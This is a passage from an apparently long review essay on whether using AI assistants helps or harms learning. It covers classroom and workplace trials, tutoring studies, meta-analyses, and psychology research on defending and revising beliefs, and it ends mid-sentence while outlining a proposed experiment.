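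AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their exam scores before they started using AI had been close to average, so they weren't simply the strongest students. This doesn't show that AI is harmless to anyone who keeps working, because these students chose to keep working and may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI. Comparing people who studied equally long also leaves out the main way AI seems to reduce learning, which is by reducing study time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a 2026 essay that opposes AI in schools, makes this objection and quotes an email from Strömberg saying that only four of the students who had used AI for more than five months spent more than 65 minutes on their homework.

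Losses in monthly exams rose with reported AI use, from about 5 percent among students who used it for up to an hour a week to about 30 percent among those who used it for five hours or more. The third of students with the best marks at the start lost 24 percent, and the weakest third lost 16 percent. This fits the finding that people who could have solved a problem themselves gain least from seeing the solution, although strong students also had more marks to lose.

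By June 2025 the loss after five months of use had shrunk to 16 percent. It also shrank in a fixed group of early users, so newcomers can't account for the trend. Students or teachers may have been adapting. If the early figures are too high, the loss may have shrunk less than it seems.

### Consultants and endoscopists

Adults at work usually want the task done, and may not mind learning nothing from it. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a 2024 randomised trial with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had little or no coding experience. Each attempted two of three 90-minute data-science tasks, such as writing code to clean up customer records or building a model to predict football results. Half received training in ChatGPT and used GPT-4. The rest received training in web searches and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers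 answer each other's questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task than those without it, and 20 and 18 points higher on the other two tasks. On coding, they scored close to 44 of the firm's data scientists, who had done the tasks without AI. Both groups of consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including one on how to handle missing data, and did equally well.

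Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants' new abilities depended on having the tool. The trial supports that, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced learning, because consultants who had struggled through the tasks with web searches knew no more at the end. Shen and Tamkin's result was different, perhaps because their programmers had enough experience to learn from their own mistakes. The consultants without AI scored 63 points below the data scientists on coding and may have been too lost to learn much. The test of what they had learned also had only five questions, too few to detect a small difference, and it came at the end of the experiment, so it didn't measure retention. Only 487 of the 986 consultants completed both tasks.

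The consultants who had used ChatGPT did understand its limits less well afterward. For four problems it couldn't solve, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. Someone who can do a data scientist's work only with ChatGPT, and overestimates what it can do, is poorly equipped to check the result.

Losing an existing skill is different from failing to gain a new one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after.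 The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

The doctors may have become less watchful after getting used to the markers. But the study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The clinics became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, against 795 in the earlier one. A bigger problem for the deskilling explanation is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients even with the AI's help, a lower rate than they had without it before. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors examined them more hurriedly, and both would lower the detection rate without any loss of skill.

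Even if the drop was real, it was in doctors' ability to spot adenomas. A doctor who misses one may still be able to explain why it should be removed.

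## When does AI help leave people understanding more?

Students sometimes do better after using AI, as they did in the trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Some chatbots built for teaching have also helped. Several meta-analyses report that AI improves learning on average, but their estimates of the size of the effect vary widely.

### A gain from ordinary ChatGPT

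Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes ran their trial at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got a short introductory text and could use the web, but only about half could use ChatGPT. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without help. They hadn't known these later tests were coming, and almost none had studied in between.

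On the first test, the control group got 56.3 percent right and the students with access to ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the control group got 49.5 percent and the gap was 5.1 points. Each gap is 0.27 SD. Both are uncertain, and the true gains could be anywhere from less than one point to about 13 points on the first test and 10 on the second. However, about a third of the students with access never used it. If access made no difference to them, the gain on the first test among those who did use it was

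6.7 / 0.67 = 10 percentage points

The essays come closer to testing whether students understood the reasons. One prompt asked which barrier to carbon capture is most important to overcome first, and how it affects the others. A week later, graders who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT rated those students' unaided essays 0.30 SD higher for style and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. Ratings for accuracy and use of evidence also rose, but these increases could be due to chance. So the trial gives good evidence that students who used ChatGPT knew more and wrote better, but weaker evidence that they understood more of the reasons.

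Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. The control group spent 53 percent of that time writing and 44 percent reading and searching. Access to ChatGPT lowered the writing share by 5.3 percentage points and raised the reading and searching share by 4.4. ChatGPT apparently did some of the drafting, which left students more time to read about the subject of the test.

Cheating explains part of the gain on the first test. About 5 percent of the control group broke the rules, and access to ChatGPT raised that figure by 12.6 percentage points. Students who cheated scored 17.4 points higher than those who didn't, so Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra cheating added at most

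0.126 × 17.4 = 2.2 percentage points

That is a third of the 6.7-point gain. The share could be higher if the cheaters were weaker students who would otherwise have scored below average, because cheating would then have raised their scores by more than 17.4 points. But the cheating was on the first test, so it is a poor explanation for the gain a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also used the chat logs to compare people who asked for direct answers with people who asked for explanations. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the control group, in standard deviations.

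| Type of use | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Explanation-seeking | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Direct-answer users handed in better essays when they had ChatGPT, but not when they had to write alone, as we would expect if ChatGPT had written much of the first essay. Whether explanation-seeking users did better a week later is less clear. The first test included only 29 direct-answer users and 43 explanation-seeking users, and students who used ChatGPT in both ways count in both groups. For the later essay, the margin of error runs from −0.45 to 0.48 for direct-answer users and from −0.13 to 0.57 for explanation-seeking users, so the two groups may not differ at all. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. Even so, these results show no sign that direct-answer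 users ended up knowing less than the control group.

Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that AI will raise learning in general. Their students had little else to do during the session, so those with ChatGPT worked as long as everyone else. In Barcaui's trial, students worked in their own time, and the ChatGPT group studied for little more than half as long as the other group. Even if ChatGPT helps people learn more per hour, they can learn less overall by stopping early.

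### Tutors built for teaching

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and his colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with good human teaching. In their trial, 194 physics students each had one lesson from the tutor and another in class, on surface tension and fluid flow. Students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time.

The AI tutor was compared with a strong class, in which students worked on problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, and explanations came after some trial and error. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, described the course as already "very, very well taught". According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he planned to use in class. He instructed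 it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

So the tutor did give answers, but it encouraged students to try first, as Kapur recommends. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI, because students using the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, and no group worked through the same activities and notes that way without AI. The trial also looked at students' first encounter with a topic. The researchers suggest using the tutor for introductions and saving class time for advanced problem-solving, and they don't claim that it can replace the rest of a course.

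*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a closer comparison, which tested an AI mathematics tutor called Numi on more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. All the students used the same software for one lesson, with videos, practice questions and worked solutions. Some, chosen at random, also had Numi, which avoided giving direct answers and guided them through their mistakes. The researchers also randomly required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They expected this rule to give students a reason to use the tutor, because a student who only wanted the answer to one question would still have to solve the next.

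On its own, the rule made students practise more without clearly helping them on a test a week later. In the first exercise, it led them to attempt 4.6 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. Students with the tutor completed about one fewer question and spent 1.6 minutes longer on each, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.

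Students who had both the tutor and the rule did best. A week later, they scored about 3 percentage points higher than students with only the rule on the question that matched the first exercise. This gain in retention was only marginally significant, and it essentially did not transfer to the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage was mainly on the easiest questions and did not extend to harder ones. Because students without the tutor could read a complete, correct solution after each mistake, the result suggests that guiding students through a mistake may teach slightly more than showing them the solution.

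A tutor like this can't help students who ignore it. In a trial of another AI tutor, Khanmigo, in the same school district, Oreopoulos and Low found that students mostly sent it bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting students to engage with the tutor.

Greater engagement also seems to explain a gain in exam scores in a high-school programming course. Both groups in the trial had an AI tutor, but for one group it adapted the order and difficulty of the problems to each student. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, published by the American think tank AEI, reports that this group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without AI. They also spent more time on the work and made more attempts. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial shows that adapting the problems to each student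 helps, but not whether having a tutor is better than having none.

### Why the averages disagree

Meta-analyses of trials of AI and learning have produced very different results. Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, report an average gain of 1.19 SD in academic achievement. A conference paper, *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?*, reports 0.69 SD. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a "living" meta-analysis updated every two months, puts the gain in mathematics at 0.52 SD as of November 2026. The averages are much smaller for programming and for the unaided tests that Contractor and Reyes pooled.

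| Meta-analysis | Studies | What the researchers pooled | Average, in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | Tests and grades in many subjects | 1.19 |
| *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* | 56 | Achievement, critical thinking, anxiety, motivation and other outcomes | 0.69 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 | Performance in mathematics | 0.52 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 14, including their own | Students' unaided tests, plus their own essays | 0.18 |
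| Maier and colleagues | 10 | Programming exams, three of them with AI available | 0.14 |

The 0.69 figure averages outcomes that don't all measure learning. A student may feel less anxious because a chatbot is doing the difficult part. If a meta-analysis includes lower anxiety as a benefit, its average gain will be larger even if the student has learned nothing.

Whether students could use AI in the final test also makes a large difference, as it did in the programming studies. If *p* is the share of studies that allow AI in the test, and the averages with and without it are again 0.76 and −0.06 SD, the overall average should be roughly

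(1 − p) × (−0.06) + p × 0.76

With three studies in ten, this gives 0.19 SD, close to the 0.14 that Maier and colleagues calculated with more careful weights. With nine in ten, it gives 0.68. A meta-analysis could therefore report a gain of nearly 0.7 SD even if students had learned nothing extra in any of its studies. Strohmaier and colleagues require studies to measure performance in mathematics, but their listed criteria don't require a test without AI.

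The measured benefit of AI also depends on the comparison group. In the Numi trial, practising without the tutor produced a gain of roughly 3 percentage points, and adding the tutor produced about the same gain again. A study that compared practice with Numi to no practice would therefore have reported a gain of about 6 points for the same tutor. The choice of comparison group may also inflate the average gain for mathematics. Strohmaier and colleagues found a gain of 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but the AI group may have gained more because it had more help. The gain was 0.21 SD when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Someone who asks a chatbot for help at home is most like the students in studies where neither group had a teacher, and for them the true average gain could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.55 SD.

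In nine of the 37 mathematics studies, teachers or researchers used AI to help prepare or deliver the lessons. These studies can show that AI helps people teach, but they provide little evidence about learners who get answers from it themselves. In 17 of the 37 studies, the researchers didn't assign the AI at random.

The published studies may also be a biased sample, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a large gain than no effect. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so bigger gains in small studies than in large ones can be a sign of this bias. Tang and colleagues found this pattern. When they extrapolated to a study with no sampling error, their estimate fell from 1.19 to −0.34 SD, with a margin of error from −1.09 to 0.41. Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear sign of the same bias in mathematics, but they describe serious problems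 elsewhere. In April 2026, a journal retracted one of the most cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT because of discrepancies in the analysis. O'Neill (2026) examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them.

The average gain of 0.18 SD from Contractor and Reyes is the most relevant here, because they looked for unaided tests and for control groups without AI. But it depends on which studies they counted. They left out experiments on professionals and on adults recruited online, which excluded the losses found by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues. They also left out the gain at Harvard, because its control group had an active-learning class. Barcaui's trial, which found a loss of 0.68 SD, seems to meet all their criteria but isn't on their list. If every result counted equally, adding it would lower the average to about 0.15 SD. Their average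 also includes results from essays that their own students wrote with ChatGPT, although they excluded such results from other studies.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.42 between studies and 0.39 between results from the same study. Together these give a standard deviation of

√(0.42² + 0.39²) = 0.57

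If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.52, nearly one in five is negative. The average can therefore be positive even with real losses in some classrooms, including those in the Turkish trial, which both Strohmaier and colleagues and Contractor and Reyes considered.

### Does the AI replace reasoning or feed it?

Contractor and Reyes think that much of the disagreement between trials comes from differences in the role AI plays. They point out that losses often occur when AI can do the practice for students, and gains when it acts as a coach. On this view, a chatbot that solves a student's equation does the reasoning the student needed to practise, while one that explains an unfamiliar term helps the student do that reasoning.

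The idea fits many of the results, including the gains from Numi and the Harvard tutor. The Turkish chatbot that gave hints avoided the loss that ordinary ChatGPT caused, and students whose chatbot withheld the answer did much better in their data-analysis exam. But it is easy to make the idea fit any result by deciding afterwards that students who learned less must have let the AI replace their reasoning. Trials that compared two kinds of AI help with the same control group are a fairer test. Contractor and Reyes summarise four of these, and the table gives the effects on unaided tests in standard deviations.

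| Trial | Less restricted AI | More guided or restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 839 Turkish school students | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Construction engineering, 95 undergraduates | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Java programming, 275 university students | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Microeconomics, 334 university students | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The first two trials support the idea. In the engineering trial (Hou et al., 2026), students given a structured way of writing prompts learned much more than those who used the AI as they liked. But in the programming trial (Bassner et al., 2026), neither ordinary ChatGPT nor a tutor designed to support students' own work made a detectable difference to what they learned.

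Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave students in Berlin microeconomics textbook passages to study with an AI tutor. Some could use the tutor throughout, while others had to read alone for ten minutes first. Students who had the tutor from the start gained more over the control group than those who read first. This is the most awkward result, because reading alone first should have protected students' own thinking. It doesn't contradict Kapur's findings, since reading alone isn't the same as attempting a problem. But it suggests that early help can be useful to people who are still trying to understand a text, much as worked examples are useful to beginners.

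In another trial, AI replaced the students' work and they seem to have lost nothing, which is hard to explain. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) let beginners aged 10 to 17 use an AI code generator while they learned Python. During training, these students did 1.67 SD better than students without it. On a test without AI, they did about as well as the other group (−0.05 SD). A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though with only 69 students that lead may be chance. The direct-answer users at Middlebury didn't fall behind their control group either. When people let AI do the work, the only harm may sometimes be that they miss a gain they could have made.

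Study time explains some results better. In Barcaui's trial and in the Chinese county, AI users spent less time studying and learned less. Students in the programming course learned more, and the adaptive tutor got them to study longer. At Middlebury, total study time was the same, but students spent more of it reading. Time can't explain everything, though, because the Harvard students learned more from their AI tutor in less time.

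There is also no consistent pattern in who benefits. At Middlebury, the quarter of students with the lowest admission-test scores gained only 0.06 SD on the first test, compared with 0.40 SD for the second-highest quarter. In the programming course, complete beginners gained most from the adaptive tutor. The difference between general academic ability and prior knowledge of a subject may explain this contrast, but Strohmaier and colleagues found only three mathematics studies that had measured students' general ability beforehand.

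The Middlebury result also conflicts with Melumad and Yun's experiments, in which people who had learned about a topic from ChatGPT wrote thinner advice than people who had used a search engine. In both cases, people learned about an unfamiliar subject and then wrote about it without AI, but only the Middlebury students wrote better after using ChatGPT. Those students had to write an essay while learning, so most had to work with ChatGPT's explanations, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants could simply read a summary.

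## Can people defend or revise a belief an AI gave them?

A student can do well on a test and still be unable to defend the answers when somebody disagrees. Experiments with AI have rarely tested this, so the best evidence comes from older research that didn't involve AI. In the 1960s, psychologists found that a single opposing essay was often enough to shake beliefs that people had never had to defend. Other psychologists found that people often keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

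### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published an experiment on cultural truisms, their term for beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth often. For some truisms, students went through a few objections and a reply to each. For others they saw only supporting arguments, or nothing at all. A few days later they faced strong arguments against the beliefs, and they changed their minds least about the truisms for which they had already dealt with some objections. McGuire compared this to inoculation, because a weak dose of the opposing case seemed to prepare people for a strong one.

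Some students read the replies to the objections, and others had to write their own. Research on the generation effect suggests that writing should have worked better. But Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and note in *Sixty Years Later* that the original averages were the same for both groups. Perhaps students who had never heard an objection to brushing their teeth couldn't think of much to write. The protection seems to have come from encountering objections together with replies, not from the effort of writing the replies.

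The original paper gave too few statistics to show how large the effects were, but McGuire (1961) reported fuller figures from a companion experiment with 168 students at the University of Illinois in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. The experiment covered four health beliefs, including that everyone should see a doctor once a year. A supporting essay argued that yearly check-ups catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. A refuting essay answered the objections that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The attack on the belief then either developed the same objections at full strength or raised new ones, such as that yearly check-ups would turn people into hypochondriacs.

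Students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 among students who had read neither a defence nor an attack, and 9.94 among those who had read only the attack. The table shows the averages for students who read a defence and then the attack. Every objection in the attack was new to students whose defence contained only supporting arguments.

| Read before the attack | Attack with the same objections | Attack with new objections |
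|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations alone gave almost complete protection against the objections they had covered and none against new ones. These students seem to have learned particular replies rather than why the belief was true. Students who had read both essays coped fairly well with new objections too. But McGuire cites earlier experiments in which refutations gave some protection against new objections, and a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains also found such protection.

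Students who read supporting arguments and met no attack rated their beliefs at 13.48, the highest average of any group. But after an attack, students who had read the same arguments rated theirs only slightly higher than those who had read nothing. An AI that gives a verdict and the reasons for it supplies this same kind of defence, so its users may feel sure of the answer and still be easy to talk out of it.

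Fransen and colleagues found much the same pattern with 679 Dutch students. Some read essays about antibiotics and about investing in education, others read nothing, and all read the attacks two to seven days later. Belief then fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The supporting arguments had again raised belief at first, so that group had further to fall. The three groups finished at 11.51, 10.97 and 10.91, so refutations left belief about half a point higher on a 15-point scale. On the antibiotics topic alone, refutations had no detectable advantage over reading nothing.

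Even without protection, the Dutch students still thought on average that the beliefs were probably true. The attacks contained what looked like factual evidence, so a student who believed it had a reason to be less sure. McGuire later told his students that he had prepared this evidence as propaganda. One of his truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors in most countries no longer recommend for healthy people.

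### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI systems can produce lasting changes in belief, even among people who start out strongly opposed. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. They then tried to find out what had caused it.

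*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, talked to an AI that argued against it, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

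| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People told that they were having a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

The last version had much less effect than the others. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining differences in the table are too small to interpret, because the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points. In the second experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message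 written for the person lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4.

So people were responding to reasons, not only taking the AI's word. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief also fell by about 11 points among people whose trust was well below average. This is more encouraging about AI answers than McGuire's results might suggest, since a person who changes their mind because of the evidence must have followed at least some of it.

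People whose belief fell may not have remembered the evidence. Straight after the conversation, they said in a sentence or two what had persuaded them, and most mentioned facts, evidence or logic. They knew what kind of thing had persuaded them, but somebody who says "it gave me facts" may not be able to repeat one, let alone use it against a friend who still believes the theory. The result after two months is also a rating of belief, and a person could give the same low rating after forgetting everything the AI said, just as Alvin Goldman's Sally still believed broccoli was healthy after forgetting the newspaper article. The researchers could settle the matter with McGuire's method, by giving people a strong case for the conspiracy theory after two months and seeing whether belief in it comes back.

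Inoculation may also protect false beliefs. In the second experiment, people who had already heard arguments against their theory and thought them weak changed their minds less than others did. The evidence is statistically thin, and the researchers did not assign anyone to hear weak arguments. But McGuire's theory predicts this result, and if it holds, a chatbot that argues badly for the truth could make a false belief harder to change.

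### Judging new claims without the chatbot

Someone who has kept the reasons should be able to use them on a new case. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, with 67 adults in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. They discussed each one with a chatbot that argued for the right answer and then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items their system got wrong.

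The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On the new items, accuracy fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Almost all of the fall came from fabricated news that people took to be real.

The study had no comparison group without AI, so this result doesn't establish that the chatbot eroded people's judgement. People may have grown bored by the third session. The study also used only 49 items in all, and the fabricated ones in that session may have been harder to spot. Another result counts against a lasting loss of skill. People made four judgements at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, and their accuracy on these fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. If they had lost the skill, they should have done nearly as badly at the start of the last session as at the end. They may have done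 worse at the end because they were tired after the conversations, or less careful because a chatbot had just been doing the checking.

The study is better evidence that the conversations taught people little. After two sessions of hearing why particular items were real or fake, people started the third no better at telling real items from fake ones. They had corrected their beliefs about those items but showed no measurable sign of having learned a method. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on new fabricated items afterwards. However, Rani and colleagues looked at many such patterns, and what the chatbot asked may have depended on the person it was talking to.

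### Explaining work already handed in

Teachers run into a version of this problem when a student hands in good work but can't discuss it. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos report that students in a New York University course on managing AI products submitted thoughtful analyses, but many could not explain even one decision in them when questioned in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos don't say how many, or which of these students had used AI. They also don't compare these students with those from before chatbots existed, some of whom presumably couldn't explain their work either.

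Over two terms, instructors gave 73 students an oral exam run by a voice AI. It asked each student about the goals, data and weak points of their own project, and then about a case from the course. The scores are hard to interpret because a poor oral defence can come from weak teaching or nerves as well as from AI use. In the first term, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, and the instructors realised they had spent too little class time on the subject. After they spent more, the next group averaged 2.70. Some students whose first language wasn't English said they knew the material but struggled to put it into words under pressure, and 83 percent of those who answered a survey in the first term found the exam more stressful than a written one.

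*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests this question less directly. The trial included 153 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University who were learning to write mathematical proofs. About half got early access to two AI tools, a chatbot and a program that commented on proofs the students had written themselves. While only they had access, these students scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, though the true difference could be anything from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

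Better homework therefore didn't lead to a detectable gain on the exam. But the exam asked for new proofs, and a student who couldn't write those might still be able to explain a proof they had handed in. Chen and colleagues recommend asking students to explain AI-assisted solutions in their own words, but they didn't test this.

One conversation from the course suggests why it might be worth doing. A student asked the chatbot to find a number that leaves given remainders when divided by two other numbers. The chatbot gave a formula with two terms swapped and invited the student to check it, but the student asked for the next step instead. A check would have taken a minute. For example, if the number has to leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 7, the correct formula gives 37, which works. The chatbot's formula gives 41, which leaves remainders 2 and 6. A student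 who could explain what each term was for would have had a good chance of noticing the swap.

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), the physicist Larry Engelhardt proposes letting students use AI to write simulations and then questioning each student alone in an exam of up to ten minutes. He first removes the explanatory comments from the code so that students can't read the AI's account aloud. He may ask a student to defend the work by explaining why anyone should believe the result, or to revise it in their head by saying which graphs would change if the mass doubled. Engelhardt is happy for students to rehearse with an AI the night before, because somebody who practises until they can answer such questions has learned what he wanted to teach.

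He tried an informal version in classes of three and five students and found that he could tell within minutes whether students really understood or were only performing understanding. That is one teacher's impression, with no independent measure of what the students understood. He planned to use the full version for the first time in autumn 2026.

### When one of the reasons fails

The student can answer Engelhardt's question about the mass only if they know how the result depends on the mass. Beliefs that rest on evidence are similar, and a simple calculation shows how much information people lack when they know only the conclusion.

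Suppose Ines and Tom ask an assistant whether a supplement helps people sleep. Before looking at any evidence, the assistant treats "it helps" and "it doesn't help" as equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. It then finds two pieces of evidence. A randomised trial got a result that is eight times as likely if the supplement helps as if it doesn't. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. A survey of users has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the assistant can multiply:

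odds = 1 × 8 × 2 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 equal a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent. Ines and Tom now both believe the supplement very probably helps, and this evidence justifies their belief.

A month later, the journal withdraws the trial because its data were invented. The trial no longer counts for anything, so its 8 drops out:

odds = 1 × 2 = 2

The right probability is now about 67 percent. Tom can work this out because he remembers that the evidence was a strong trial and a weak survey. Ines remembers only the 94 percent, which could have come from quite different evidence.

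| Evidence behind the 94 percent | Right probability once the trial is withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Trial 8, survey 2 | 67% |
| Trial 2, survey 8 | 89% |
| Trial 16, no survey | 50% |
| Survey 16, no trial | 94% |

Ines doesn't know which row she is in. If she stays at 94 percent, she is too confident, and if she goes back to 50 percent, she ignores the survey's evidence. She may not react at all, because she has no indication that the withdrawn trial had anything to do with her belief.

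She could ask the assistant again, and if its information includes the withdrawal, she will get the right answer faster than Tom. But she needs some reason to ask. Tom's advantage also has limits. People don't remember likelihood ratios, so he will probably manage only a rough "much less sure than before, but still more likely than not". And if the same people had run the trial and the survey, he would have to question the survey too, which takes more than remembering how strong each piece of evidence was.

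### Why people with reasons may still not revise

Tom has what he needs to revise his belief, but he may not do it. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed this in a 1975 experiment. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented feedback after each choice. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, others 17 and others 10. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and that the scores did not reflect how well anyone had done. Even so, students given high scores still believed they had done better, and would do better in future, than students given low scores believed of themselves.

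Psychologists call this belief perseverance. A likely explanation is that people start explaining a result as soon as they hear it. A student with a high score might remember that she is a good judge of character. When the score turns out to be false, she still has the memory, which now seems to be a reason in itself to believe she did well. In another experiment, Ross and his colleagues also told students how belief perseverance works, which largely removed the effect on their views of themselves.

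Explaining a text helped Chi's pupils understand the heart, but explaining a claim can also make people slower to give it up when they no longer have evidence for it. In a 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and later revealed that the cases were fictional. People tended to go on believing in the link, and more so if they had written an explanation of it. This wasn't entirely unreasonable, because the thought that bold people act quickly in a fire may give the belief some support even if the cases were made up. But it gives less support than the cases seemed to, and people found it hard to tell the two apart.

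People also keep using information they know to be false. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint when answering questions about the smoke or the explosions. The correction had left them without a cause for the fire. When the reports pointed to another cause, such as arson, people relied on the paint less.

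Rani and colleagues review this research on the continued influence effect. They note that detailed corrections rarely remove the effect altogether, and that an alternative explanation helps. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories often gave alternative explanations. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell furthest when the AI's first message rebutted a person's claims with contrary evidence, flaws in their logic and alternative explanations. The AI usually used these together, so it isn't possible to tell how much the alternative explanations contributed. Still, an assistant that has to withdraw an answer would probably do better to say what is true as well as that the answer was wrong.

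Writing may help a correction too. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, Miller, Wozniak and colleagues found that, among students with mistaken beliefs about psychology, those who wrote an essay in favour of the correct view changed their minds more than those who read one. As in the firefighter experiment, people became more attached to whatever they had argued for, which in this study was the correct view.

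These findings suggest two opposite guesses about Ines. She might drop her belief easily once the assistant tells her it was wrong, because she has no explanation of her own to sustain it. Or she might keep it, because she can't see that the correction affects her belief.

### An experiment on both abilities

Hardly anyone has tested these guesses. McGuire tested whether students could defend beliefs they already held, but not whether they could revise them. Ross and his colleagues tested whether people revised their beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was false. Costello and colleagues had an AI deliver the conclusions and measured whether people kept believing them, but not whether they could argue for them. None of these studies gave people correct answers from an AI and then challenged those answers days later with both good and bad arguments.

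Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. People could judge a dozen claims like the one about the sports drink, with an assistant that is always right. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of four groups:

1. The assistant gives only the verdict.
2. It gives the verdict and the reasons for it.
3. It gives the verdict, the reasons, and replies to two likely objections.
4. The person tries to reach a verdict first, and then gets the same text as the second group.

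A week later, without the assistant, everyone would say how sure they were of each verdict and then face a challenge to it. Half of the challenges would be unsound, such as the objection that the sports-drink trial in athletes was randomised, and half would be sound, such as a new trial in people who don't exercise. People would write a reply and say again how sure they were. Graders who didn't know which group anyone was in could mark the replies.

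The measure that matters is how well people tell the two kinds of challenge apart:

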